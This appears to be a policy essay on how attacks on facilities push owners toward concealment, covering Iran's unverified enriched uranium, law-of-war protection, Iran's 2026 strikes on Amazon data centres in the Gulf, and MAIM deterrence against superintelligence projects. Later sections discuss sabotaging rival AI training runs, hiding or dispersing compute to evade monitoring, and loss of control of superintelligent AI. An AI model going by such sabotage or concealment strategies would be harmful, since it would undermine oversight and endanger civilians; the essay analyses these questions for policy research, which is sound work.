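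Enriched uranium is easier to move than an enrichment plant. The IAEA estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran told the agency as the attack started that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, but did not explain them. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in February 2026 described regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The tunnels appeared to have escaped destruction, and the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the stock was intact.

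Nobody outside Iran has been able to check. Reuters explained in 2025 that the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but by November 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's for 17 months. They also could not locate about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors track nuclear material by measuring a starting quantity and recording every later change. After a long gap, they have to reconstruct the record, largely from information the state provides. Bombing makes this harder because it creates innocent explanations for missing material. If a future count came up 40 kilograms short, the uranium might be under a collapsed ceiling, or someone might have removed it.

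| Period | Where inspectors could go in Iran |
|---|---|
| 2016 to February 2021 | Declared sites, centrifuge workshops and, on request, suspect locations |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared sites |
| Autumn 2025 | Many undamaged declared sites, but none of the bombed ones |
| March to November 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power plant |

Inspections were first interrupted for the inspectors' safety, and by the end of June 2025 the IAEA had decided to withdraw them all. On 2 July, eight days after the fighting ended, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors regained some access that autumn. In a statement to the board on 19 November, Grossi described inspections at many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The next day, the board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran cancelled the agreement under which inspectors were returning.

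The war that began on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. The June 2025 strikes had left 13 declared facilities untouched, three of them at Bushehr. A year later, Iran was refusing inspectors access to the other ten as well as to the bombed sites, so damage and dangerous rubble alone cannot explain its refusal. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, credits Russia with keeping Bushehr open to inspectors. The law of war gives nuclear power stations special protection, but Iran reported four attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor.

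Iran says that monitoring cannot proceed while the country is under military threat, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as legal cover for their strikes. Both wars followed critical IAEA findings, but that does not show that inspectors helped anyone choose targets, and Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for years. Still, a government that believes the accusation will expect inspection to increase its risk of attack. This is an extreme case of the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, in which monitoring endangers the state that accepts it. The United States also recently offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which allowed Tehran to argue that the money might tempt inspectors to spy.

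### Suspected new sites

Iran has continued to dig since the first strikes. According to another report in Asharq Al-Awsat, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images to track construction of a fortified complex inside a mountain at Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from the Isfahan nuclear site. Workers began clearing ground in December 2025, and rubble from tunnelling appeared in April 2026. When finished, the outer security fence will enclose about 50 square kilometres.

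The analysts do not know what the complex is for. They think it may be for missiles or other major weapons but cannot rule out nuclear work. Iran has built many similar fortified sites, and this one stands out mainly for the speed of construction. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* had earlier identified a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible place for Iran to rebuild its centrifuge programme.

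Work at Behjatabad began six months after the bombing. That timing fits displacement, but Iran could also have been at risk of another war and wanted somewhere safe for its missiles. Satellite images revealed the site within months and have shown it growing, but they cannot show what Iran intends to put inside. An inspector with complementary access could visit and take samples.

### What the cases can support

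Fuhrmann observes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare. Attackers bomb programmes they already distrust, so countries that already have secrets are more likely to be attacked. Comparing Iran with India would therefore exaggerate the effect of bombing on secrecy. India and Pakistan could also retaliate against each other's nuclear sites, and the threat of retaliation may have protected those sites more than the treaty did.

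The order of events in Iraq and Iran is better evidence. Iraq began its covert programme after the raid, and Iran closed its declared sites, which inspectors had been visiting almost daily, after the strikes. In both countries, outsiders knew less for a period after an attack on known sites. The evidence that Iran has moved its weapons-related work to new sites is much weaker, because inspectors can lose track of uranium even if nobody has moved it.

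None of these countries was offered a safe harbour. India and Pakistan exchanged promises not to attack but did not agree to inspections, while Iraq and Iran were inspected with no reliable promise that they would be left alone. In November 2026, Iran, China and Russia proposed something closer to a safe harbour, in which inspectors would return once the fighting ended and there were credible guarantees against further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied the next day that Iran could not suspend its safeguards obligations on its own, and they want inspectors to return before Iran receives protection.

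## The law of war, protected places and the data centres struck in 2026

The law of war protects many places without any inspection. Its main safeguard against abuse is that a place loses its protection when one side uses it for fighting, which gives owners a reason to keep military work out of protected buildings. But the enemy usually judges whether they have done so, often from a distance and with little information.

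### How places gain and lose protection

Under the law of war, every object is either civilian or a military objective, and armies may attack only military objectives. The standard definition of a military objective comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. "Use" means what the object does now, and "purpose" means what its owner intends for it later. A school becomes a military objective if an army sets up a command post in it, but it normally becomes civilian again when the army leaves.

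Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, explains that customary law still holds them to the same basic rules. Even when the target is a military objective, attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and they must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

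A few kinds of place have extra protection under the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 protocol or the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property.

| Place | Why or when the law protects it | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It treats the sick and wounded | Acts harmful to the enemy, outside its medical work, that continue after a warning |
| Dam | An attack could release water and kill many civilians | Regular, significant and direct military support beyond the dam's normal function, if an attack is the only feasible way to stop it |
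| Nuclear power station | An attack could release radiation and kill many civilians | Supplying electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, if an attack is the only feasible way to stop it |
| Registered cultural refuge | It is far from military targets and has no military use | Military use or, in exceptional cases, unavoidable military necessity |

The rule on nuclear power stations covers only plants that generate electricity. It therefore applies to Iran's reactor at Bushehr but not to its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

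The hospital rule comes closest to a safe harbour, because a warning gives the staff or the army a chance to remove whatever is causing harm and keep the hospital's protection. But no neutral inspector confirms that the harmful activity took place or has stopped.

### The safe areas in Bosnia

In April 1993, Bosnian Serb forces were closing in on Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia crowded with refugees. The UN Security Council declared the town a safe area that nobody should attack, and in May it added Sarajevo, Tuzla, Bihać, Goražde and Žepa. Only Srebrenica and Žepa had agreements to disarm, and the Bosnian government had no duty to withdraw its troops from the other four.

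The UN secretary-general's 1999 report on the fall of Srebrenica describes how military and civilian life mixed in these towns. By the spring of 1995, army corps had their headquarters in Tuzla and Bihać, the general command was in Sarajevo, and Goražde had an ammunition factory. The defenders of Srebrenica had handed over mostly unusable weapons and kept many others.

Armed forces sheltered in the safe areas in the sense that they benefited from a promise meant for civilians. However, much of the military presence was there before the safe areas were created, because the army was defending its own towns. The clearer violation was in Srebrenica, where the defenders kept weapons they had agreed to give up.

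Bosnian Serb commanders cited raids from Srebrenica to justify attacking it. The UN report found that the raids had little military significance and that many were searches for food, because Serb forces were blocking aid convoys. In June 1995, in what seems to have been the largest raid, the raiders killed up to four Serbs and stole about 100 sheep. Two weeks later, Serb forces captured the town, then murdered thousands of men and boys. The report calls the raids a pretext for a plan to create an ethnically pure territory.

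UN planners had estimated that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Security Council chose an option with 7,600. According to the report, a safe area must either be demilitarised with the agreement of both sides or have a credible force to defend it, and the UN had confused the two. Military use of the safe areas for shelter weakened them, because even a minor breach gave the attacker an excuse. But the attacker wanted the territory, so stricter disarmament would probably not have saved Srebrenica without a stronger defence.

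### A register that few governments used

The Hague Convention offers special protection to a limited number of refuges for movable treasures and to centres containing very important monuments. A government must apply to have each site entered in an international register. The site must have no military use and must be an adequate distance from any large industrial centre or important military target, such as an airfield, port, main road or busy railway station. The distance rule does not apply to a refuge that bombs are unlikely to damage, such as a deep mine. A site near a port or station can also qualify if the government promises not to use that port or station in wartime.

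In the register's first four decades, governments registered Vatican City and eight refuges in Austria, West Germany and the Netherlands. They later withdrew some of these entries. Most great museums and cathedrals are in cities, close to stations and main roads, so few could meet the distance rule. Other governments could also object to an entry, and in 1972 several blocked Cambodia's attempt to register Angkor and other sites because they did not recognise the Cambodian government. Enemies and thieves can also learn from the register where a country keeps its most valuable objects, though it is hard to know how many governments avoided registering sites for that reason.

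A 1999 protocol created a second list with no distance rule. Governments have used it more than the first, sometimes during wars. Ukraine obtained provisional protection for 20 sites in 2023, and Lebanon for 34 in 2024. This suggests that the first list's conditions deterred governments at least as much as the fear of revealing locations. But the Ukrainian and Lebanese sites were mostly famous buildings and ruins whose locations were already known. A secret store of paintings is a better comparison for a hidden computing cluster, and its owner would risk more by registering it because registration could reveal where it is.

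### What Iran hit

Commercial data centres have no special protection under the law of war, only the ordinary protection given to civilian objects. This did not prevent an attack on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

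The centres belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones. These are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another. If one building fails, others nearby can usually take over its work.

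The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Halverson reported in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* that two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired, while the third kept working under a heavier load. Banking was disrupted, and SMEX, a digital rights group, lists a taxi and delivery platform and two payment companies among the other services affected.

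Backups in a neighbouring zone protect against accidents, which rarely happen in several places at once, but an enemy can choose to hit several zones. Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* reports that a second Bahrain zone failed in April and that Iran attacked an Amazon site there again on 21 July. As of September, AWS could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the UAE zones. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes the company admitting that the damage was more than its backup arrangements could withstand.

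US and Israeli forces also attacked data centres, bombing at least two in Tehran on 5 March, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* points out that Iran had hit a Microsoft site in Be'er Sheva, Israel, in 2025, though many accounts call the Amazon strikes the first deliberate military attack on a commercial data centre.

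### Whether the Amazon centres were lawful targets

Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If that was the real purpose, the strikes were unlawful, because an attacker must identify a military objective before attacking it. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran suspected military use. In July, Iran gave a plainer reason, saying that Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence.

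According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, there is no public evidence that the centres struck in March were supporting military operations. Amazon has a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, but US rules generally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on US military premises, so storing it in the Gulf would have needed special permission. Klonowska and Schmitt consider it more plausible that a military would run AI there, since nearby computers respond faster. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether a military was using the centres.

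Under the prevailing rule, an attacker who is unsure whether an object is civilian must treat it as civilian. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, conclude that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that the strikes were unlawful unless the centres had a military use or were almost certain to acquire one, but say that there is not enough public information to determine whether either was true.

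Lawyers also disagree about what would make a shared data centre a target.

#### Contracts and future use

Klonowska and Schmitt argue that a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target, because the particular building has to serve the military or be expected to. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US military academy at West Point, takes a broader view. In their view, a contract for military use can show how the enemy intends to use the equipment, and exceptionally powerful computers might qualify as targets because of what they could do for an army. They reject any general presumption that data centres are targets, but their approach would leave a large AI cluster more exposed than a building full of ordinary web servers.

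Past military use matters less than current use. The Intercept (2026) asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international law scholar, about an Amazon site in Indiana that had helped to build Claude, an AI model the US military reportedly used in the war. Kalpouzos said the site's status depends on what it is doing when it is attacked. It could become a target if it is still training a model for use in military operations, for example to recognise objects better.

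#### Copies in other buildings

Suppose an army keeps the same intelligence files in five data centres. Alcala and Nasu suggest that destroying one of them might not give the attacker the military advantage the law requires. Klonowska and Schmitt think it would, but that the advantage would be small and would therefore justify less civilian harm. UNIDIR thinks backups should not affect whether there is an advantage. Spreading copies across sites makes the data harder to destroy and, under the first two approaches, also gives each building some legal protection.

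#### The other customers

If an army rents one server hall out of 100, the usual view is that the entire building becomes a military objective. When an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest, the United States and Israel leave damage to the other 99 halls out of the proportionality calculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would require the attacker to weigh that damage. Under both approaches, the attacker counts people injured nearby and patients who die because a hospital has lost essential services, but not the inconvenience of a banking app that stops working.

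On the American and Israeli view, a single military tenant can therefore deprive every other customer of most of its protection. Moffet and Travers, by contrast, argue that attacking a shared centre may be unlawful even if armed forces use it, because a drone cannot single out the military servers. If attackers accepted that argument, an army would gain a great deal from moving its work into a civilian building.

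Mark Lattimer's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Lieber Institute, 2026) cites International Criminal Court rulings that an attack on a military target can still be a war crime if it is also aimed at civilians. This matters for the strikes on Amazon's data centres because RUSI suggests Iran also wanted to frighten investors and disrupt ordinary life.

### Separating military from civilian computing

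Moffet and Travers want states to keep military and civilian data centres physically apart, much as they should keep munitions factories out of residential areas. States must already take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, but UNIDIR treats it as an open question whether that duty requires separate buildings.

Some military data is already kept separate from civilian data. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions, in Iowa and Virginia, for the Pentagon. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) recommends strict divisions within shared systems when full separation is not feasible. *In the Line of Fire* (2026), by the lawyers Hickey, Glick and colleagues, warns that many companies cannot yet separate military and civilian work either physically or in software, particularly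 when a government buys an ordinary commercial product.

Separating military from civilian data centres would discourage sheltering, but it could also encourage secrecy. A building that does only military work is a clear target, so its owner has a strong reason to keep its location secret. Amazon has not disclosed the locations of its Pentagon-only regions. Separation would make civilian sites safer to declare and military sites harder for rivals to find.

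An attacker would also need reason to believe the separation was real. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to tell potential enemies that their facilities are civilian and explain what harm an attack would cause. But cloud systems can move work between buildings within moments, and even the provider may not know what a customer is doing. Without inspection, a promise that a data centre has no military customers is about as hard to check as India's and Pakistan's lists of nuclear sites.

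### What has dispersed so far

The best-documented movement since the strikes is of data and computing work. AWS advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere after the March attacks, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed in April. Like bank deposits, the data proved much easier to move than buildings. The move was geographic displacement, but the customers were escaping drones and had no need to hide where they went.

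New data centres may also be built in less exposed places. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the project would probably become a network of sites across the country, some underground. Officials were also considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside mountains. The report relies on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not determine how close the plan was to being final. Work continues on the 1-gigawatt first phase, near an air base that hosts US troops, and the developer, G42, says the whole project is progressing as planned.

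Other forecasts are less specific. Rest of World, a technology news site, quotes Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger of Oxford University, who thinks a move to many small data centres is "very possible" but says they are harder to build and more expensive to maintain. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reports that analysts expect businesses to spread their data over more locations, with Europe likely to benefit. Pure DC, a British operator, paused its investments in the region after damage to a UAE site, but has not yet moved them elsewhere.

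If the UAE does disperse its campus, it will do so to protect it from attack, but the new sites could also be harder to inspect. Inspectors can watch one enormous site more easily than ten smaller ones, and satellites can see little of a facility inside a mountain. Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow raised the same ambiguity between protection and concealment. A credible promise not to attack the campus might have removed much of the reason to disperse or bury it.

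### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that one country keeps in another under its own law, with protections similar to those of a diplomatic mission. The government could keep working from the copies abroad if war or disaster destroyed its computers at home. Estonia set up the first, in Luxembourg, and Monaco followed in 2021. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to attract data embassies, and Saudi Arabia published a draft in 2025. According to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*, the idea was niche until the war and competition over national AI systems brought it wider attention.

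Rest of World reports that one Gulf lawyer expects the strikes to make data embassies mainstream, while a consultant says most states do not yet find them worthwhile. Each data embassy requires an agreement between two governments, and no multilateral treaty supports them.

A data embassy's immunity binds the host country but not that country's enemies, so most of the embassy's physical safety comes from being in a peaceful country. Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia prevents Luxembourg officials from searching the servers without consent, but it places no duty on a third country at war with either of them. Iran struck a data centre in Bahrain even though Bahrain had presented itself as neutral ground for other countries' data.

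Data embassies are closed to inspection, which could be a problem for arms control if they held AI chips rather than government records and tax files. If a government could put thousands of chips under the same immunity, the host could not check what they were being used for, and inspectors from an AI agreement might have no right to enter unless the agreement overrode that immunity. No existing or proposed data embassy is known to serve the purpose of keeping AI chips from inspection.

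### The digital emblem

A red cross on a hospital roof shows pilots that the law protects the building. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem to do the same for computer systems, using a cryptographically secured marker that software can read. Military hackers who broke into a network would learn that it belongs to a hospital, a medical unit or certain humanitarian organisations. The emblem would only make existing legal protection visible. An internet standards body set up a working group on it in July 2025, and a prototype followed in July 2026.

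The emblem would not have helped Amazon, because it is for specific protected users, not commercial data centres in general, and a drone operator is unlikely to check it. At most, a hospital that rents space in a shared centre could mark its own records and servers, which might persuade a careful hacker to leave them alone.

Some experts the ICRC consulted feared that the emblem would lead criminals and hostile states to valuable, poorly defended systems. The Hague register raises a similar problem. But many hospital systems are already easy to identify from their names and network addresses, so the emblem may reveal little that a determined attacker could not discover. An owner who thinks the risk too high could also leave a system unmarked without losing its legal protection.

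The other fear is misuse, since a military could put the emblem on its own servers to deter attacks. The law already forbids such misuse of the physical red cross, but copying a digital mark is easier than painting a red cross on a roof. The designers propose that governments or other recognised authorities vouch for each emblem, so that software can reject forgeries. This would stop an outsider from inventing an emblem, but it would not stop a dishonest government from approving one for a military system. A genuine emblem on a hospital's server also would not prove that only the hospital was using the server.

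## Threats to sabotage AI projects, and where data centres are then built

Iran struck Amazon's data centres during a war that had other causes. A state might also attack a data centre because of the AI that its owner is developing there. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

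### How the threat would work

Other states would have reason to fear a country that alone possessed superintelligence, because it might develop weapons that overcome their nuclear deterrents, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) regard the step most worth deterring as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

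Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would begin by covertly sabotaging training runs. If the project continued, they would escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres or their power supply. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation, MAIM threatens to attack first, so Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it can work even when nobody can prove who was responsible for the sabotage.

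The threat works only if rivals can see a project, recognise the danger and damage it without starting a larger war. MAIM's supporters therefore want data centres built far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to say what would provoke them, make their projects visible to rivals, and avoid drastic measures to protect them from attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a government that favours MAIM should not adopt the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what it is doing.

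Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to take hold, with the United States as the leader and China as the state making threats. The estimate gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but they suggest that even a fairly sympathetic analyst thinks MAIM will probably not take hold.

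### Why an owner would hide, bury or disperse

In the owner's choice model, an owner facing an 80% risk of attack on an open site preferred a hidden one, even with no forbidden work to hide. MAIM raises that risk by design for the most advanced projects.

Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), lists concealment, hardening and spare capacity among the ordinary defences against attacks on AI projects. Mueller points out that a state cannot "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". Placing likely targets near civilians can also discourage an attack, because a strike there would be more likely to escalate. This would mean building close to a city, the opposite of what MAIM requires, and endangering the residents.

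Several of MAIM's critics recommend measures that would undermine it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want American AI to be able to withstand attacks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describe a more aggressive option, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and threatens massive retaliation. They call this option risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

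Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that protecting them would slow their owners down. This is a good argument against burying a gigawatt campus quickly, but a weaker one against dispersal, which the United Arab Emirates was already considering after the Gulf strikes. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's ranking average about 206 megawatts of capacity each. If their owners split that capacity into 20-megawatt sites, an attacker would face more than 1,000 targets. Whether those sites could train a leading model together depends on progress in distributed training, which Wildeford and Delaney expect to make AI less dependent on any one place.

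### What rivals could still see

It is hard to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence, even when the rival conceals nothing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or spread over too many laboratories. Spying can raise tensions too, since an agent who learns how advanced a project is may also steal its methods.

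Iskander Rehman similarly argues, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, that the first superintelligence would probably leave no physical trace like the one left by the first Soviet nuclear test. American and British aircraft detected that test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result.

According to Arnold, a government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for dominance, or it might miss a real bid because the decisive advance was a new algorithm.

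Concealment can make a government miss more dangerous projects and raise more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a government watches 20 large foreign projects, one of which is dangerous. If its analysts flag 80% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones, they will on average flag 0.8 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so about 70% of alarms are false. If concealment lowers the first rate to 50% and raises the second to 20%, the averages become 0.5 and 3.8, and about 88% of alarms are false. A cautious government would then hold back, which would weaken its threat of sabotage, while a frightened one would attack and usually hit a harmless project.

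Mazarr, Mueller and Rehman worried most about what a frightened government might do. In a joint critique that Mazarr quotes, they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. They also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, objects that MAIM's argument is circular. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect, and may need inspections to detect it. The state could threaten unrelated assets instead, but its rival would have reason to resist that as blackmail.

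MIRI proposes setting the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor either of these more easily than an intelligence recursion. But a rule against concentration would give owners another reason to split their chips among small sites, so enforcing it would require counting chips across all of them.

### Whether hiding gives the owner away

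Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. States will spy on one another and consider sabotage with or without written rules, and clear warnings should make mistakes less likely. They also say deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the limit.

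Defenders of deterrence answer MIRI's charge of circularity by arguing that deterrence can start with the espionage states already carry out and develop into agreed verification. They say security at most AI laboratories is lax, so rivals can already see a good deal. If so, the threat of sabotage can deter before inspections begin, but it would weaken as owners improved their security unless inspections were in place by then.

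The paper also considers an owner who hardens a project despite warnings and demands for transparency. The owner would have to divert money from research, and rivals would have "ample confirmation" of hostile intent. Owners who expected this might decide that hiding was not worth it.

That inference is sound only if innocent owners rarely harden their sites. After the Gulf strikes, any commercial operator has a reason to build underground, and RAND researchers recommend dispersal for purely defensive reasons. Mueller notes that many such measures pose little or no threat to others. Hardening after a specific warning is stronger evidence of an owner's intentions than hardening in general, but it still doesn't distinguish an owner planning a bid for dominance from one afraid of being attacked by mistake. A comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, proposes instead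 that states agree to keep their compute centralised and unhardened, though an owner would need a good reason to accept such exposure.

### How much time strikes would buy

A quantitative model posted online in 2026 estimates how much attacks on compute would delay American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It starts from the "effective compute" a project needs, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as chips. It then combines a forecast of global compute with Epoch's data on how each country's chips are distributed, and assumes that more compute also speeds up software progress. It sets China's share of world compute at 9% by the time of the attack. Finally, the model removes the compute an attack would destroy and calculates how much later each milestone would arrive.

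| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 50% to 90% of existing compute | Little delay, because new chips soon replace the losses |
| Chip supply | Leading chip and packaging plants | Peak delay nearly ten times longer, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both | Existing compute and future supply | Similar peak delay, but late attacks remain more effective |
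| Both, with repeated strikes | Also 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

Attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years, and no more than three years if they came in the last year before superintelligence. An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, some with several buildings to destroy separately, in a country with nuclear weapons. Early attacks would achieve more, but governments would then have the least evidence that an attack was necessary.

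The defender can also pool the compute that survives an attack. In the model, the government gives the leading company 90% of the remaining compute and of everything built later, and the company stops serving customers and uses it all for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip plants. If the attacker hits only the chip plants, the company may end up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

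These results depend on the defender continuing to build at the planned rate, whatever the cost. Investors and insurers might abandon data centres that had become targets, which would lengthen the delay. The model also assumes that most compute stays in a few very large clusters, so dispersal would create more targets. It leaves out attacks on researchers, and it assumes that AI speeds up its own development in the final stages, which limits how much time an attacker can gain.

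MIRI doubts that the prospect of a delay would deter a government that believed its survival was at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja aim only to hold back a dangerous project for some years while states develop something more stable. A few years could be enough if governments used them to negotiate. However, the model's author expects the defender to respond by moving its leading projects into dispersed, hardened sites under military control. Iraq's covert nuclear programme after the Osirak raid is a precedent.

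### Sparing data centres that accept inspection

The opposite approach would be to treat inspected data centres as safe harbours, with a promise not to attack them. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal that sets out who inspects, what work is forbidden, which attacks the promise covers and how a site loses its protection. Three authors or groups have proposed parts of it.

| Proposal | Promise not to attack | Inspection |
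|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No binding promise, though rivals would have less reason to attack harmless sites | Yes, obtained through the threat of sabotage |
| Mazarr | Formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress | Not a condition |
| Rehman | Some private AI laboratories declared off limits in wartime | None |

Mazarr proposes that the United States hide and disperse its AI infrastructure while exchanging these promises. This protects the country if China breaks its promises, but gives up the main benefit of a safe harbour, which is that owners no longer need to hide their assets.

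Suppose the United States is ahead and accepts inspection, and China promises not to sabotage the inspected sites. China would learn more from inspections than its spies could reliably tell it, and would be less likely to mistake a cloud service for a bid for dominance. Its intelligence agencies could also concentrate on looking for undeclared sites. American owners could build large, efficient campuses without paying to bury or disperse them.

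The Americans would give up some secrecy in return. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn that inspections could expose military weaknesses by revealing algorithms, training data and patterns of use. Military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors might have to examine both.

The value of China's promise depends on how dangerous its threat was. The strike model suggests that a Chinese missile attack on American compute would be almost infeasible, so a promise not to launch one is worth little. A promise not to carry out cyberattacks or covert sabotage would be worth more, because China is more capable of both. But such attacks are hard to trace, so the United States might not know whether China was keeping its word. The United States might also suspect that inspectors were helping the saboteurs, much as Iran accused nuclear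 inspectors of serving its enemies.

The bargain would be more balanced if both countries opened their sites, because a country that broke it by attacking would probably lose its own protection and its access to the other's data centres.

### Whether the promise would survive a decisive lead

China would have the strongest reason to break its promise if an inspected site were about to give the United States a decisive lead. In another invented example, China would lose 100 if the United States gained that lead, an attack would halve the chance of this, and China would lose 30 from American retaliation. If the chance is 10%, an attack reduces China's expected loss from the American lead by only 5, less than the 30 it would lose from retaliation, so it keeps its promise. Attacking becomes worthwhile once the chance exceeds 60%. If an attack could reduce the chance by only a fifth, it would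 never be worthwhile, and China's promise would be believable mainly because its threat of sabotage was weak.

A promise to spare an inspected site will therefore hold, and be believed, only if the site stays well short of a decisive lead. The agreement would have to forbid the work most likely to produce that lead, such as an intelligence recursion, and inspectors would have to notice any such work early enough for rivals to respond.

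Once the United States had a decisive lead, it might no longer need the promise. It could expel the inspectors and defend the site, and China would then depend on American restraint. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any earlier commitment that would still bind a country in that position, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. The United States could train the AI itself to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same safeguard, but Delaney doubts that it would accept such a tight constraint. China would also need a way to check that the AI had been trained like this and that no other version existed.

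Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so there may never be a moment when a single data centre suddenly gives its owner control over everyone else. Governments would then find it much easier to keep a promise not to attack inspected sites. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and a government that agrees with them will be reluctant to give up the option of attacking.

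## Where AI chips went when export controls tightened

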